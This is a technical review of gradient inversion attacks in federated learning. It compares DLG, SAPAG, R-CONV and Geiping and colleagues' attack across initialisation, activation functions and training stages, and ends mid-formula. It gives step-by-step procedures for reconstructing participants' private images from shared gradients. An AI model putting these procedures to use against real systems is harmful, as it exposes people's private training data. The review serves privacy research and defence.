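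In tests on text, however, *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with *SAPAG*, found that normal weights could give larger gradients than uniform weights when both had similar ranges. The gradient entries from normal weights still crowded more heavily around zero. This suggests that the small gradients in *SAPAG* came from the small weights, while the crowding may be partly due to the shape of the distribution. To handle the crowding, *TAG* adds absolute differences between gradient entries to DLG's distance. An absolute difference has the same slope whether it is large or small, which gives the many small entries more influence. The attack recovered up to 1.5 times as many words and word fragments as earlier ones.

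*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared Kaiming, LeCun and orthogonal weights, three standard initialisations that all scale with the width of the layer. The attacker was a malicious participant who saw only the combined update of ten participants, each of whom took five local steps on batches of 100. The attacker reconstructed images using the Adam optimiser and an autoencoder, a network that generates images from a short code. The table shows the typical pixel error after ten rounds of training, when the attacker only observed the updates.

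| Dataset | Kaiming | LeCun | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.291 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.336 |

Kaiming weights were the hardest to attack on both datasets, and the order stayed the same when the attacker also sabotaged the training. Yue and colleagues suggest that Kaiming weights make the network easier to train and its gradients harder to invert. The differences are small, however. None of the reconstructions was good, given that a blank picture would have an error of about 0.31 on MNIST. The comparison is also weak evidence about the contrast in *SAPAG*, because none of the three recipes gives weights as large as DLG's uniform ones in wide layers, and ten rounds of training had already changed the weights.

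Two more tests of DLG on the same LeNet-5 would help separate the effect of the weights' size from the effect of their distribution's shape. One would use normal weights with a standard deviation of 0.289, and the other would use uniform weights as narrow as the Xavier ones. Until someone runs them, size is the better-supported explanation for DLG's failure, and the effect of shape remains uncertain. The distinction matters less for a real federated system, because standard recipes and PyTorch's defaults both give narrow weights, and the wide uniform weights DLG worked on had to be set on purpose.

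## Sigmoid against ReLU: the effect of the activation function

Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the sigmoid function in their image networks because DLG needs a network that is twice differentiable. ReLU causes problems for DLG's optimiser, but other attacks can reconstruct images from ReLU networks. Properties other than smoothness also matter, since one attack that works with sigmoid fails with other smooth functions.

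### How a ReLU unit can stop the search

Backpropagation multiplies by the slope of each activation function, so a participant's gradient depends on these slopes. DLG differentiates the gradient again, so it also uses the activation function's second derivative.

The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at an input of 0, where it does not exist. An attack on a ReLU network still runs because PyTorch uses a slope of 0 at that point, but the second derivative does not indicate when a unit is close to switching on or off.

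For example, take a single unit with a weight of 1, a bias of 0 and a private input of 2. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output, after the activation function φ, is fixed at 1. The gradient for the weight is then

∂loss/∂w = φ′(x) · x

With ReLU, the participant sends 1 · 2 = 2. If the attacker's dummy input is −1, the slope of ReLU is 0, the dummy gradient is 0, and D = (0 − 2)² = 4. At −1.1 or −0.9 the dummy gradient is also 0, so D is still 4. The slope of D is exactly zero, so an optimiser that follows slopes cannot move the dummy input.

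With sigmoid, the participant sends a gradient of 0.105 · 2 = 0.210. At the dummy input of −1, the slope of sigmoid is 0.197, so the dummy gradient is 0.197 · (−1) = −0.197 and D = (−0.197 − 0.210)² ≈ 0.165. The dummy gradient rises by 0.106 per unit of input at this point, so the slope of D is 2 · (−0.407) · 0.106 ≈ −0.09. D falls as the dummy input rises, so the dummy moves towards 2.

With the weight gradient alone, the search would stop before reaching 2, at an input of about 1.15, which also gives a gradient of 0.210 because sigmoid is steeper there. But DLG matches the gradients of all trainable weights, including biases. The bias gradient is 0.105 for an input of 2 and 0.183 for an input of 1.15, so adding it to D removes the false match, and the search continues to 2. For the ReLU unit, adding the bias gradient raises D at −1 from 4 to 5, but D is still flat there.

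ReLU causes no difficulty if the dummy input starts out positive, because the dummy gradient is then x and D is the parabola (x − 2)², whose minimum is at 2. Half of DLG's random starting values are negative, so half of all starts would fail in this example. Sigmoid also has bad starts below about −1.5, where D falls as the dummy moves away from the target, but only about 7% of starting values are that low.

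Inactive units are less of a problem in a real network than in a single-unit example because each image feeds thousands of units. The active ones still give the optimiser a direction, and others may become active as the pixels change. However, units that are inactive for the dummy image contribute nothing to the slope of D, and the zeros that ReLU outputs for the private image remove some of the equations that determine that image.

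### What the jumps do to L-BFGS

In the ReLU example, if D includes only the weight gradient, its slope is 0 at −0.1 and −3.8 at 0.1. L-BFGS would estimate a curvature of −3.8 / 0.2 = −19 from a step between these two points, although the true curvature is 0 on one side of the jump and 2 on the other.

L-BFGS needs positive curvature to choose a downhill step, so programs usually discard negative estimates. In a deep network, a step across a jump can also produce a very large positive estimate, which makes L-BFGS take tiny steps. A bad estimate stays in L-BFGS's record and can affect many later steps.

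Geiping and colleagues note that the curvature of D depends on third derivatives of the loss, which L-BFGS struggles to approximate in a ReLU network because the higher derivatives are discontinuous.

D itself can also jump. In the example with the bias gradient included, D is 5 just below an input of zero and 4 just above it. The slope on the left is 0, so it gives the optimiser no indication that a small step to the right would lower D.

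### Tests that change only the activation function

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison. They used an attack called CI-Net on a ResNet-18 with different activation functions, using 64 images from each dataset. Like DLG, CI-Net matches gradients, but it produces the dummy image with a second network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. The attack ran for 2,000 iterations with the Adam optimiser.

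CI-Net reconstructed images well with sigmoid but failed with ReLU and tanh. On CIFAR-100 it also failed with GELU and with two variants of ReLU that have a non-zero slope for negative inputs. Tanh and GELU are both smooth, so a twice-differentiable network is not enough for this attack to work. CI-Net does not use L-BFGS, so that optimizer cannot explain these failures.

Guo and colleagues attribute the result to how close each function is to a straight line. They measured the inputs to the activation functions and found that most lay between −2 and 2. They argue that sigmoid is approximately linear in that range and that the other functions are not.

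The explanation is plausible, although sigmoid curves considerably between −2 and 2. Its slope falls from 0.25 at zero to 0.105 at 2, or 42% of its maximum. Tanh has the same S shape but is compressed horizontally by a factor of two, and its slope at 2 is only 7% of its maximum. GELU's slope rises from about −0.09 at −2 to 1.09 at 2. Halving the inputs to tanh would give it exactly the same shape as sigmoid, so attacking a network with this change would be a good test of the explanation.

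Other evidence suggests that replacing ReLU with a smooth function may not help an attacker much. *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (2022) compared several kinds of privacy attack on convolutional networks and transformers. Using GELU did not improve the attacks, but removing activation layers did. The paper attributes this improvement to networks with fewer activation layers preserving more information.

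Attacks that reconstruct a training example from a finished model's weights, without a participant's gradient, show a roughly similar pattern. In one such test on MNIST, the average MSE was 0.0182 with ReLU and 0.0085 with sigmoid. With leaky ReLU, whose slope also jumps but is never zero, it was 0.0092, so ReLU's zero slope probably mattered more than the jump.

### ReLU compared with other design choices

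Du and colleagues tested how much ReLU matters relative to other parts of a network. They started with a small convolutional network that used ReLU, biases, 3 by 3 kernels, one-pixel padding, two max-pooling layers and one dropout layer. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of features, and dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero during training. They changed one component at a time and ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on each version.

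| Change | LPIPS (lower means a closer copy) |
|---|---|
| Remove max pooling | 0.0000 |
| Remove ReLU | 0.0011 |
| Enlarge kernels to 4 by 4 | 0.0012 |
| Remove dropout | 0.0043 |
| None | 0.0044 |
| Increase padding to 2 pixels | 0.0071 |
| Shrink kernels to 2 by 2 | 0.0299 |
| Remove biases | 0.0327 |
| Increase padding to 3 pixels | 0.0506 |
| Shrink kernels to 1 by 1 | 0.1507 |

Removing ReLU reduced the LPIPS score by three quarters, but the attack had already produced very close copies with ReLU in place. Du and colleagues count a reconstruction as failed when its LPIPS is above 0.1, and only the 1 by 1 kernels gave a score that high. They list dropout among the components whose removal makes a network substantially more vulnerable, but removing it changed the score by only 0.0001.

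They explain ReLU's effect by saying that it sets features to zero, which leaves less information about the image. The test cannot separate this from the effect on the optimiser, because removing ReLU also removes the jumps. The test also puts no other activation function in ReLU's place, so it does not show how sigmoid would have compared. Removing the biases hurt the attack more than using ReLU did. In the one-unit example, the bias gradient ruled out the false match.

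Du and colleagues also cut skip connections in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, one at a time. As the error signal travels back through a block, it is multiplied by the block's weights and activation slopes, and the skip connection adds a copy of the signal that bypasses them. Cutting any single connection made the reconstructions worse, sometimes badly enough to count as failures. Cuts near the input did the most damage, as in Zhu and Blaschko's test.

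In two DenseNets, which connect each layer to all later layers in the same block, removing some of these connections made most reconstructions unrecognisable, and removing more made all of them unrecognisable.

The most surprising result came from GoogleNet and Inception-v3, which contain blocks with kernels of several sizes side by side. The attack failed when it matched GoogleNet's full gradient, with an LPIPS of 0.205. Matching only the gradient of the first such block, which holds 2.3% of the network's weights, improved the score to 0.088. For Inception-v3, matching only the gradient of the first block, which holds 1.1% of the weights, improved the score from 0.267 to 0.086.

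The full gradient includes the block's gradient, so it contains at least as much information about the image. When reconstruction from the full gradient fails, the cause must therefore be the search. Du and colleagues suggest that the full gradient is harder to match.

### Attacks that work through ReLU

Geiping and colleagues replaced L-BFGS with Adam, which needs only the slope of the objective, and recovered images from ResNets with ReLU. Guo and colleagues ran this attack on an untrained ResNet-18 and scored 22.0 dB on single CIFAR-10 images, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.08. The copies were imperfect but far better than a blank picture. CI-Net's failure with ReLU therefore doesn't show that a ReLU network's gradient contains too little information to recover the image.

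ReLU can even help an attacker when the participant sends the gradient of a batch. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of gradient inversion, notes that fully connected layers with ReLU can leak their inputs without any tampering. Suppose a batch contains (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and a ReLU unit in the first layer is active only for the first input. If the unit's output error for that input is −0.5, its averaged weight gradients are −0.05 and −0.2 and its averaged bias gradient is −0.25. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 0.2 and 0.8, exactly the first input. Sigmoid's slope is never zero, so both inputs would normally contribute to the gradient and the division would give a blend of the two.

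Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, avoid the search altogether. They found that DLG's results got much worse when they switched from sigmoid to ReLU, while their own method, R-CONV, kept its quality. R-CONV solves equations from the end of the network to the beginning:

1. Divide the weight gradients of the first fully connected layer by its bias gradients. This gives the layer's inputs, which are also the outputs of the last convolutional layer.
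2. Use the fully connected layer's weights and bias gradients to calculate how the loss changes with each of those outputs.
3. Multiply by the slope of the activation function to get the convolutional layer's output errors.
4. Solve for the convolutional layer's inputs. Each of its weight gradients is a sum of inputs multiplied by output errors, which are now known.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for earlier layers until the image is recovered. For these layers, step 2 uses the weights and output errors of the convolutional layer that has just been solved.

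Unlike R-GAP, this method does not have to undo the activation function. Step 3 needs only the slope, which the attacker can calculate from the output a:

| Activation function | Slope, calculated from the output a |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | a · (1 − a) |
| Tanh | 1 − a² |
| ReLU | 1 if a is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1 if a is zero or positive, otherwise a small constant |

An output of zero from ReLU does not reveal the input, but it does reveal that the slope was 0.

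On a few images from CIFAR-100 and MNIST, R-CONV had an average MSE of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.093 for DLG. R-CONV took about 6 seconds per image and DLG took 61. DLG's error is about what a blank picture would score, so the comparison shows that R-CONV did well but is little evidence of how well DLG can do. On CIFAR-10, R-CONV's error was 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ and R-GAP's was 0.0056.

R-CONV still needs enough equations. If it uses only weight gradients, the layer must have at least as many filters as the width of its input times the height, divided by the number of positions in the kernel. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a 5 by 5 kernel, this is 1,024 / 25, which rounds up to 41 filters. The first layer in DLG's public code has 12, so an attacker would also need equations from that layer's outputs, and ReLU removes some of these. Eltaras and colleagues also recovered larger images and batches,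 but only with activation functions that they could fully invert.

Their method also has difficulty with GELU and SiLU, which dip below zero before rising, so two inputs can give the same output. SiLU, for example, returns −0.2 for inputs of about −0.55 and −2.4. Its slope is 0.24 at the first and −0.10 at the second, and the attacker can't tell from the output which slope to use. Eltaras and colleagues suggest such functions as a defence.

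That defence may not hold against other attacks. *ARES* (2026) recovered single images from a small convolutional network with a PSNR of 82 dB for GELU, 86 dB for SiLU and 78 dB for ELU, another smooth relative of ReLU. For batches of 32, it recovered 93% of the images with SiLU and 97% with ELU. But to make GELU and SiLU behave like ReLU in the batch attack, the attacker rescales some of the network's weights, which an honest-but-curious server is not allowed to do.

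### Where sigmoid fails: saturation

Sigmoid's own weakness is that it saturates. *Rank Matters* (2024), a study of a related attack, notes that the slopes of sigmoid and tanh fall towards zero as the input grows, while ReLU's does not.

In the one-unit example with sigmoid, the slope of D at a dummy input of 10 is about 0.0002. It has the right sign but is hundreds of times smaller than at −1. At 20, the slope is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is under the default stopping threshold of PyTorch's L-BFGS, so DLG's search ends there even though D is not zero. With ReLU, the slope at 20 is 36, and the dummy input moves back towards 2.

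Saturation is unlikely to be a problem at ordinary pixel values if most inputs to the activation functions lie between −2 and 2, as Guo and colleagues measured. The exceptions are a bad L-BFGS step and very large weights. Restarting from new noise can fix the first, but with very large weights the private image may saturate the units, and the participant's gradient then contains little information about the image.

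## Trained against untrained networks: the 2020 comparison

Zhu and colleagues wrote that DLG could work at any point in training, but they tested it only on random weights. A year later, in *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping and colleagues tested it on trained networks. DLG's combination of squared distance and L-BFGS failed, while a new attack that compares only the directions of gradients still produced recognisable images. Training only partly explains DLG's failure, because the same combination also failed on an untrained ResNet.

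### The comparison on 100 images

Geiping and colleagues attacked the first 100 images of CIFAR-10's validation set, one at a time. They used the small sigmoid network from DLG's public code and a 20-layer ResNet with ReLU, each with random weights and again after training. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the PSNR in decibels.

| Network | Weights | Squared distance and L-BFGS (DLG) | Geiping and colleagues' attack |
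|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Untrained | 46.25 ± 12.66 | 18.00 ± 3.33 |
| Small network | Trained | 13.24 ± 5.44 | 18.08 ± 4.27 |
| ResNet | Untrained | 10.29 ± 5.38 | 19.83 ± 2.96 |
| ResNet | Trained | 6.90 ± 2.80 | 13.95 ± 3.38 |

On the small network, training raised DLG's typical pixel error from 0.005 to 0.22. A plain image in CIFAR-10's average colour would have an error of about 0.25 (a PSNR of 12 dB), so DLG did little better than that on the trained network. On the ResNet, it did worse than the plain image even before training.

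Unlucky starting noise is unlikely to explain the L-BFGS failures, because Geiping and colleagues gave L-BFGS 16 restarts per image on the small network and 8 on the ResNet, while they ran their own attack only once. They list a learning rate of 0.0001 for L-BFGS, where Zhu and colleagues used 1. L-BFGS still produced near-perfect copies on the untrained small network at that rate, but a different rate might have worked better in the other three cases.

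With both networks untrained, DLG scored 36 dB lower on the ResNet than on the small network. L-BFGS works poorly with ReLU, as the previous section explained, and the small network's large final layer and wide random weights had also made reconstruction easier. Training the ResNet lowered the score by only another 3.4 dB, but the attack had already failed on the untrained ResNet, so the small drop is not evidence that training matters little for a ResNet. The small network gives the clearest evidence that training matters, because training lowered its score by 33 dB while the architecture and activation function stayed the same.

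Geiping and colleagues' attack scored 18 dB on the small network both before and after training, far below DLG's score on the untrained version. One reason may be that their attack also rewards smoothness, so its objective is lowest at an image slightly smoother than the private one.

Geiping and colleagues' attack scored about 6 dB lower in PSNR on the trained ResNet than on the untrained one, yet they report that the images from the trained network looked better. Misplaced objects, which are common in reconstructions from trained networks, lower PSNR sharply.

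All 100 images came from the validation set, which the networks had not trained on. In a real federated system, a participant usually sends gradients for the same images over many rounds. The network may fit those images better than new ones, which would make their gradients smaller and the attack harder.

### How training shrinks the gradient

The explanation starts with the output errors that Zhao and colleagues used to read labels. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. The errors are −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. Suppose that after training, the correct class has a probability of 0.999 and the other nine share the remaining 0.001 equally. The errors are now −0.001 and about 0.00011, each 900 times smaller than before.

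The gradients of all earlier layers shrink in proportion, because backpropagation computes a layer's errors by multiplying the next layer's errors by weights and activation slopes and summing the products. If the weights and the image stay the same, dividing the output errors by 900 divides every gradient entry by 900 and every squared distance by 900², or 810,000. Training also changes the weights, so the factor in a real network will differ, but Geiping and colleagues observed much smaller gradients in trained networks than in untrained ones.

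The effect on DLG is easiest to see with two unrelated pictures that get the same class probabilities. Suppose the feature vectors that enter the last layer both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The table shows the last layer's weight gradients.

| Probability of the correct class | Length of each gradient | Squared distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 1 |
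| 0.999 | 0.0011 | 0.0000022 | 1 |

A trained network rarely assigns random noise to the correct class with high confidence, so the dummy gradient starts out large. DLG can remove nearly all of the distance D by turning the noise into any image that the network confidently assigns to that class. D is then about two millionths, even if the image looks nothing like the training input.

The search has little slope to follow from there. A difference of two millionths, spread over a change in 3,072 pixel values, gives derivatives well below 10⁻⁷, the threshold at which PyTorch's L-BFGS stops by default. This would explain why DLG's images from the trained small network were so poor, although Geiping and colleagues do not report the final value of D in those runs.

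A very small D can therefore mislead an attacker who has no original image to compare with. Dividing D by the squared length of the observed gradient gives a better check. In the example, this ratio is 2 in both rows, which shows that the gradients do not match.

In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) also attribute weaker reconstructions in later rounds to how gradient descent works.

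### Poor scaling and lost information

Shrinking a gradient does not by itself destroy information, because computers usually store gradient entries with about seven significant digits, whether the entry is 0.9 or 0.001. An attacker can multiply both gradients by 900 to bring the distance between them back to an ordinary size. DLG has difficulty here because of poor scaling. The differences between images are still in the gradient, but the optimiser treats them as negligible.

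Information is lost when different images have identical gradients, for example when their gradients are all exactly zero. Geiping and colleagues consider this rare in practice, because networks train for a limited time, on random batches and on randomly altered copies of the images.

Noise of a fixed size can also hide a small gradient. In the 2019 tests, noise with a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01) did not stop DLG. A gradient entry of 0.1 is ten times larger than this noise, but if it shrinks by a factor of 900, it becomes about 90 times smaller than the noise. Multiplying the noisy gradient by 900 would enlarge the noise by the same factor, so no choice of distance function can restore the original ratio of gradient to noise.

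When an attack fails because the attacker's calculations are too imprecise, the gradient can appear to have lost information. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that on YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector, the attack's objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between the random starting image and the private image. Attacks failed in single precision, the usual format with about seven digits, and needed double precision, which has about sixteen. The paper used cosine distance, which ignores the gradient's length, so ignoring length does not solve every problem of scale.

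### The new attack step by step

Geiping and colleagues replaced both the distance and the optimiser. Their attack looks for the image that minimises

1 − (∇W′ · ∇W) / (‖∇W′‖ · ‖∇W‖) + α · TV(x′)

where every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the dummy gradient and the observed one, TV is the total variation of the dummy image, and α sets how much smoothness counts. The attacker does the following:

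1. Read the label from the last layer's gradient and keep it fixed.
2. Start from random noise.
3. Compute the dummy gradient and its cosine distance to the observed gradient.
4. Add α times the total variation.
5. Differentiate the sum with respect to every pixel, and keep only the sign of each derivative.
6. Pass the signs to Adam, which updates the pixels, and force any pixel outside the valid range back into it.
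7. Go back to step 3, dividing the step size by ten after three eighths, five eighths and seven eighths of the iterations.

Each run in the comparison on 100 images had 4,800 iterations, and the step size fell after iterations 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200. Geiping and colleagues report that these runs took much less time than L-BFGS.

Cosine distance compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. If the observed gradient is (0.003, 0.004), a dummy gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is 100 times longer but has the same direction, so the cosine distance is 0. For a dummy gradient of (0.4, 0.3), the cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. Scaling both gradients to length 1 and taking half the squared distance between them gives the same results. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already fits the example. Its direction determines how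 a training step on that example would change the network's predictions for other examples, so they expect the direction to carry more information about the image.

Cosine distance ignores the gradient's length, which makes brightness ambiguous in the bias-free two-class model from the discussion of twin data. The gradient in that model is always a multiple of the image, so the cosine distance is zero at every level of brightness, while the squared distance was zero at only two. Total variation then favours the darkest version. Adding a bias removes the ambiguity, as it did for squared distance.

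The total variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6. If the same values alternate, as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the total is 1.8. The penalty therefore removes speckle that has little effect on the gradient, but it can also blur real detail.

The penalty works well with cosine distance, which always lies between 0 and 2, so the same weight α can suit both an untrained and a trained network. With squared distance, the matching term in the ten-class example would shrink by a factor of 810,000 while the penalty stayed the same. The search would then tend toward a nearly flat picture unless the attacker reduced α.

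*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference between the two attacks in terms of probability. DLG's objective is right if all images are equally likely and the observed gradient contains Gaussian noise. Geiping and colleagues' objective treats smooth images as more likely and depends only on the gradient's direction.

Geiping and colleagues gave Adam only the sign of each derivative, an idea from work on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. The sign is the same whether the derivative's size is 1 or 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser keeps moving even when the objective is nearly flat. Adam averages the signs over recent steps, so a pixel moves by the full step if its derivative keeps the same sign and barely moves if the sign keeps flipping. Pixels can therefore still settle at precise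 values.

### Which changes mattered

Geiping and colleagues also removed parts of their attack one at a time, testing it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaging the results over ten images.

| Version of the attack | PSNR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 20.12 dB | 1.02 |
| Squared distance instead of cosine distance | 15.13 dB | 0.70 |
| No total variation | 19.96 dB | 0.75 |
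| L-BFGS instead of Adam | 5.13 dB | 0.50 |

Replacing Adam with L-BFGS lowered PSNR by 15 dB, and replacing cosine distance lowered it by 5 dB. Total variation made almost no difference to average PSNR, and Geiping and colleagues describe the benefit of signed gradients as minor. On this network, DLG's optimiser therefore reduced reconstruction quality more than its distance did.

The table is harder to interpret partly because the network uses ReLU. L-BFGS might have failed on it even before training, and there is no matching table for an untrained ResNet-18. The squared-distance result also depends on α. If Geiping and colleagues used the same α for both distances, some of the lost 5 dB may come from too much smoothing.

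The more useful test would be to run L-BFGS on the trained small network, where ReLU is not a factor, with the squared distance multiplied by a large constant. This would show how much of the 33 dB drop comes from poor scaling alone.

Another experiment in the same paper made a trained network's output errors large again by changing only its last layer. The server swapped two rows of that layer's weights, and the matching biases, so that the network confidently gave images of one class the label of the other. The attack then worked reliably on the images that Geiping and colleagues show, with higher PSNR scores. An honest-but-curious server is not allowed to make this change, but the test is informative because the attack used cosine distance, which ignores the gradient's length. The improvement suggests that high confidence also changes the gradient's direction in a way that makes the search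 harder.

Making the network deeper gave little protection. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the attack averaged 22.0 dB for a ResNet-18 of standard width, 21.6 dB for a ResNet-34 and 21.0 dB for a ResNet-50. Widening the ResNet-18 from 16 to 128 base channels raised the average from 19.0 to 22.9 dB, but results varied more between runs.

Researchers still use the attack as a baseline. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) compares it with newer methods on a fully connected network trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

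### Several local steps

Geiping and colleagues also claim that federated averaging does not protect privacy, but they tested this claim on an untrained network. In one example, a participant took 100 local steps on a single image with a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack's reconstruction scored 19.4 dB, almost the same as the 19.8 dB after one step. With five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it scored only 5.0 dB. They dismiss that failure because a rate that high would make training diverge.

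The low learning rate probably explains the success with 100 steps. Together, those steps move the weights about as far as a single step at a rate of 0.01. The weights hardly change along the way, so the update is close to the same gradient added 100 times.

Du and colleagues later got much worse results from the same kind of attack. With batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the average LPIPS rose from 0.019 after one local update to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. The average after two updates was already past their threshold for failure.

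### What goes wrong on trained ImageNet networks

For a more realistic test, Geiping and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They used every thousandth image from the validation set to avoid choosing only favourable examples. The results varied widely. The attack clearly reconstructed two pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, but recovered almost nothing of a picture of a black swan.

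Many of the reconstructions had features typical of the class rather than the individual picture. A capercaillie, a large grouse, had bluer feathers than in the original, and an owl from another test had larger eyes. Training makes the network respond to patterns that distinguish the classes, so adding such a pattern to the dummy image can bring its gradient closer to the observed one. Details that don't help with classification have less effect on the gradient, so the search is less likely to recover them accurately.

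Other examples from a trained ResNet-18 show the same bias. The attack recovered a German shepherd very well. In another picture, it recovered a giant panda much more clearly than the tree stump beside it. It did not recover the writing on an ambulance or the number of petals on a flower. Du and colleagues found a similar loss of detail in ImageNet pictures of clocks, where two kinds of attack recovered the outline but not the time.

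These errors are harder to spot than DLG's speckle. An attacker without the original would have no reason to suspect that the owl's eyes are wrong. Sharp detail in a reconstruction from a trained network is therefore weak evidence about the private image, even when the reconstruction shows the right kind of object.

Most objects in the ResNet-152 reconstructions were also out of place, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as shifted or cropped ones. The network learns to give the same answer wherever the object is, so its gradient may contain less information about position.

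Changing the padding on a smaller convolutional network tested the role of position directly. Standard zero padding surrounds the image with zeros, so the network responds differently near an edge than in the middle. Circular padding joins the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom. The attack recovered a fairly good image with zero padding, but with circular padding, in a network built to be fully insensitive to shifts, it split the object apart and could not locate it.

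In the circular network, the gradient contains no information about the image's position. Shifting the image, with pixels wrapping around the edges, leaves the output unchanged for any weights, so it leaves the gradient unchanged too. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 1,024 such shifts, and no attack can use the gradient to choose between them. Insensitivity to shifts that a network learns from data augmentation is only approximate, and it holds for the trained weights but not for every set of weights near them. Two shifted copies of an image can therefore produce the same output but different gradients, which gives an attacker some information about position.

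### A second comparison, on four-layer networks

Chen and Campbell also compared trained and untrained networks. They took two of their small networks, each with three convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and tanh activations, and trained them for 300 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and birds. They then tried to reconstruct two images that the networks had not seen. The table shows the average MSE for each attack, including one that combines cosine distance with total variation.

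| Network | Weights | DLG | Cosine distance and total variation | R-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Untrained | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.055 |
| First | Trained | 8 × 10⁸ | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Second | Untrained | 0.095 | 0.22 | 0.041 |
| Second | Trained | 406 | 0.74 | 0.034 |

DLG's errors were far larger on both networks after they were trained. Chen and Campbell suggest that trained networks produce smaller and less varied gradients. The attack with cosine distance also got worse, which smaller gradients alone cannot explain because cosine distance ignores the gradient's length. However, this attack had scored worse than a blank picture even before training, so the test is weak evidence about how well Geiping and colleagues' method works on trained networks.

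R-GAP, which solves equations instead of searching, did slightly better on the second network after training than before. Training therefore had not removed the information R-GAP uses, and DLG failed on that network because its search failed. On the first network, R-GAP's error quadrupled after training, so training may have made the equations harder to solve accurately. With only two images, differences between individual images could also explain part of these changes.

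### SAPAG after 1, 5, 10 and 100 epochs

SAPAG, the attack by Wang and colleagues, divides the squared difference between the gradients by the variance of the observed gradient. If training shrinks every gradient entry by a factor of 900, the squared difference and the variance both shrink by a factor of 810,000, and their ratio stays the same. SAPAG should therefore be much less sensitive than DLG to the size of the gradient.

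They tested this on the sigmoid LeNet-5 from their experiments with initial weights, after training it on CIFAR-100. They again used L-BFGS, and show reconstructions of one training image and one validation image. After one epoch, both reconstructions had very little noise. After ten epochs, they had more noise, but the objects were still recognisable. Wang and colleagues write that images were also recognisable after 100 epochs.

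This supports the view that poor scaling causes much of DLG's trouble on small, smooth networks, because L-BFGS could still recover images from a trained network once the distance adapted to the gradient. But Wang and colleagues give no scores for these reconstructions and do not show DLG's results on the same trained networks. SAPAG's other changes to DLG may also have contributed to the recovery.

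The gradients may also not have shrunk much. Wang and colleagues report that the gradients got smaller but not by how much, and they don't give the trained networks' accuracy. A small sigmoid network may still be unsure about many CIFAR-100 images after training. For instance, if training raised the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.3, the output error for that class would only change from −0.99 to −0.7.

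Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between images the network had trained on and images it had not. This also suggests the network had not fitted its training images closely, since a close fit would have made the gradients of those images much smaller than those of new images. SAPAG's success after 100 epochs therefore does not show that SAPAG would work on a network that classifies a participant's images with near certainty.

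## From the first round to the last: vulnerability over the course of training

Du and colleagues attacked nine networks in every round of a federated training run to find out when during training an attack stops working, which comparing random weights with fully trained ones does not show. They concluded that gradient inversion works only in the early stages. That seems to contradict Geiping and colleagues, who recovered recognisable images from trained ImageNet networks.

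### Nine networks over 100 rounds

The nine networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, GoogleNet, Inception-v3 and three versions of VGG, an older design without skip connections. Five participants trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. In each round, each participant made ten passes over its own data, in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.01. Du and colleagues then ran Geiping and colleagues' attack, with its total variation penalty, against the current weights.

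The attack worked best in the early rounds. On VGG-11, PSNR started high but fell below 10 dB after about 15 rounds and stayed there. At 10 dB, the typical pixel error is 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is larger than the error from guessing a plain image in CIFAR-10's average colour.

Du and colleagues plot test accuracy next to the reconstruction scores and report that networks resist the attack better as they fit the data better. They do not name an accuracy at which recovery stops, so the study gives operators no threshold to apply to other systems.

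After fifteen rounds, with ten passes per round, each participant had gone through its data 150 times. If the five participants shared CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally, each had taken nearly 12,000 steps. A FedSGD system takes one step per round, so its vulnerable period could last for thousands of rounds.

The attack in this test probably received the gradient of a single step, not a participant's whole update for the round. Each participant took hundreds of steps per round, and in other tests by Du and colleagues, a handful of steps made reconstruction fail, even on untrained networks.

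### Input-Gradient Smoothness Analysis

To explain the decline, Du and colleagues introduced Input-Gradient Smoothness Analysis (IGSA), which measures how strongly the gradient responds to tiny changes in the private image. They reason that a smoother function is easier for an attacker to search because it has fewer false minima.

The experimenter computes IGSA as follows:

1. Choose K = 10,000 points within a radius of 0.001 of the private image X.
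2. At each point X_k, compute J(X_k), the table of derivatives of every gradient entry with respect to every pixel.
3. Weight the layers by a list of numbers ω, and take the length of the result.
4. Average these lengths over all the points, and take the reciprocal.

As a formula,

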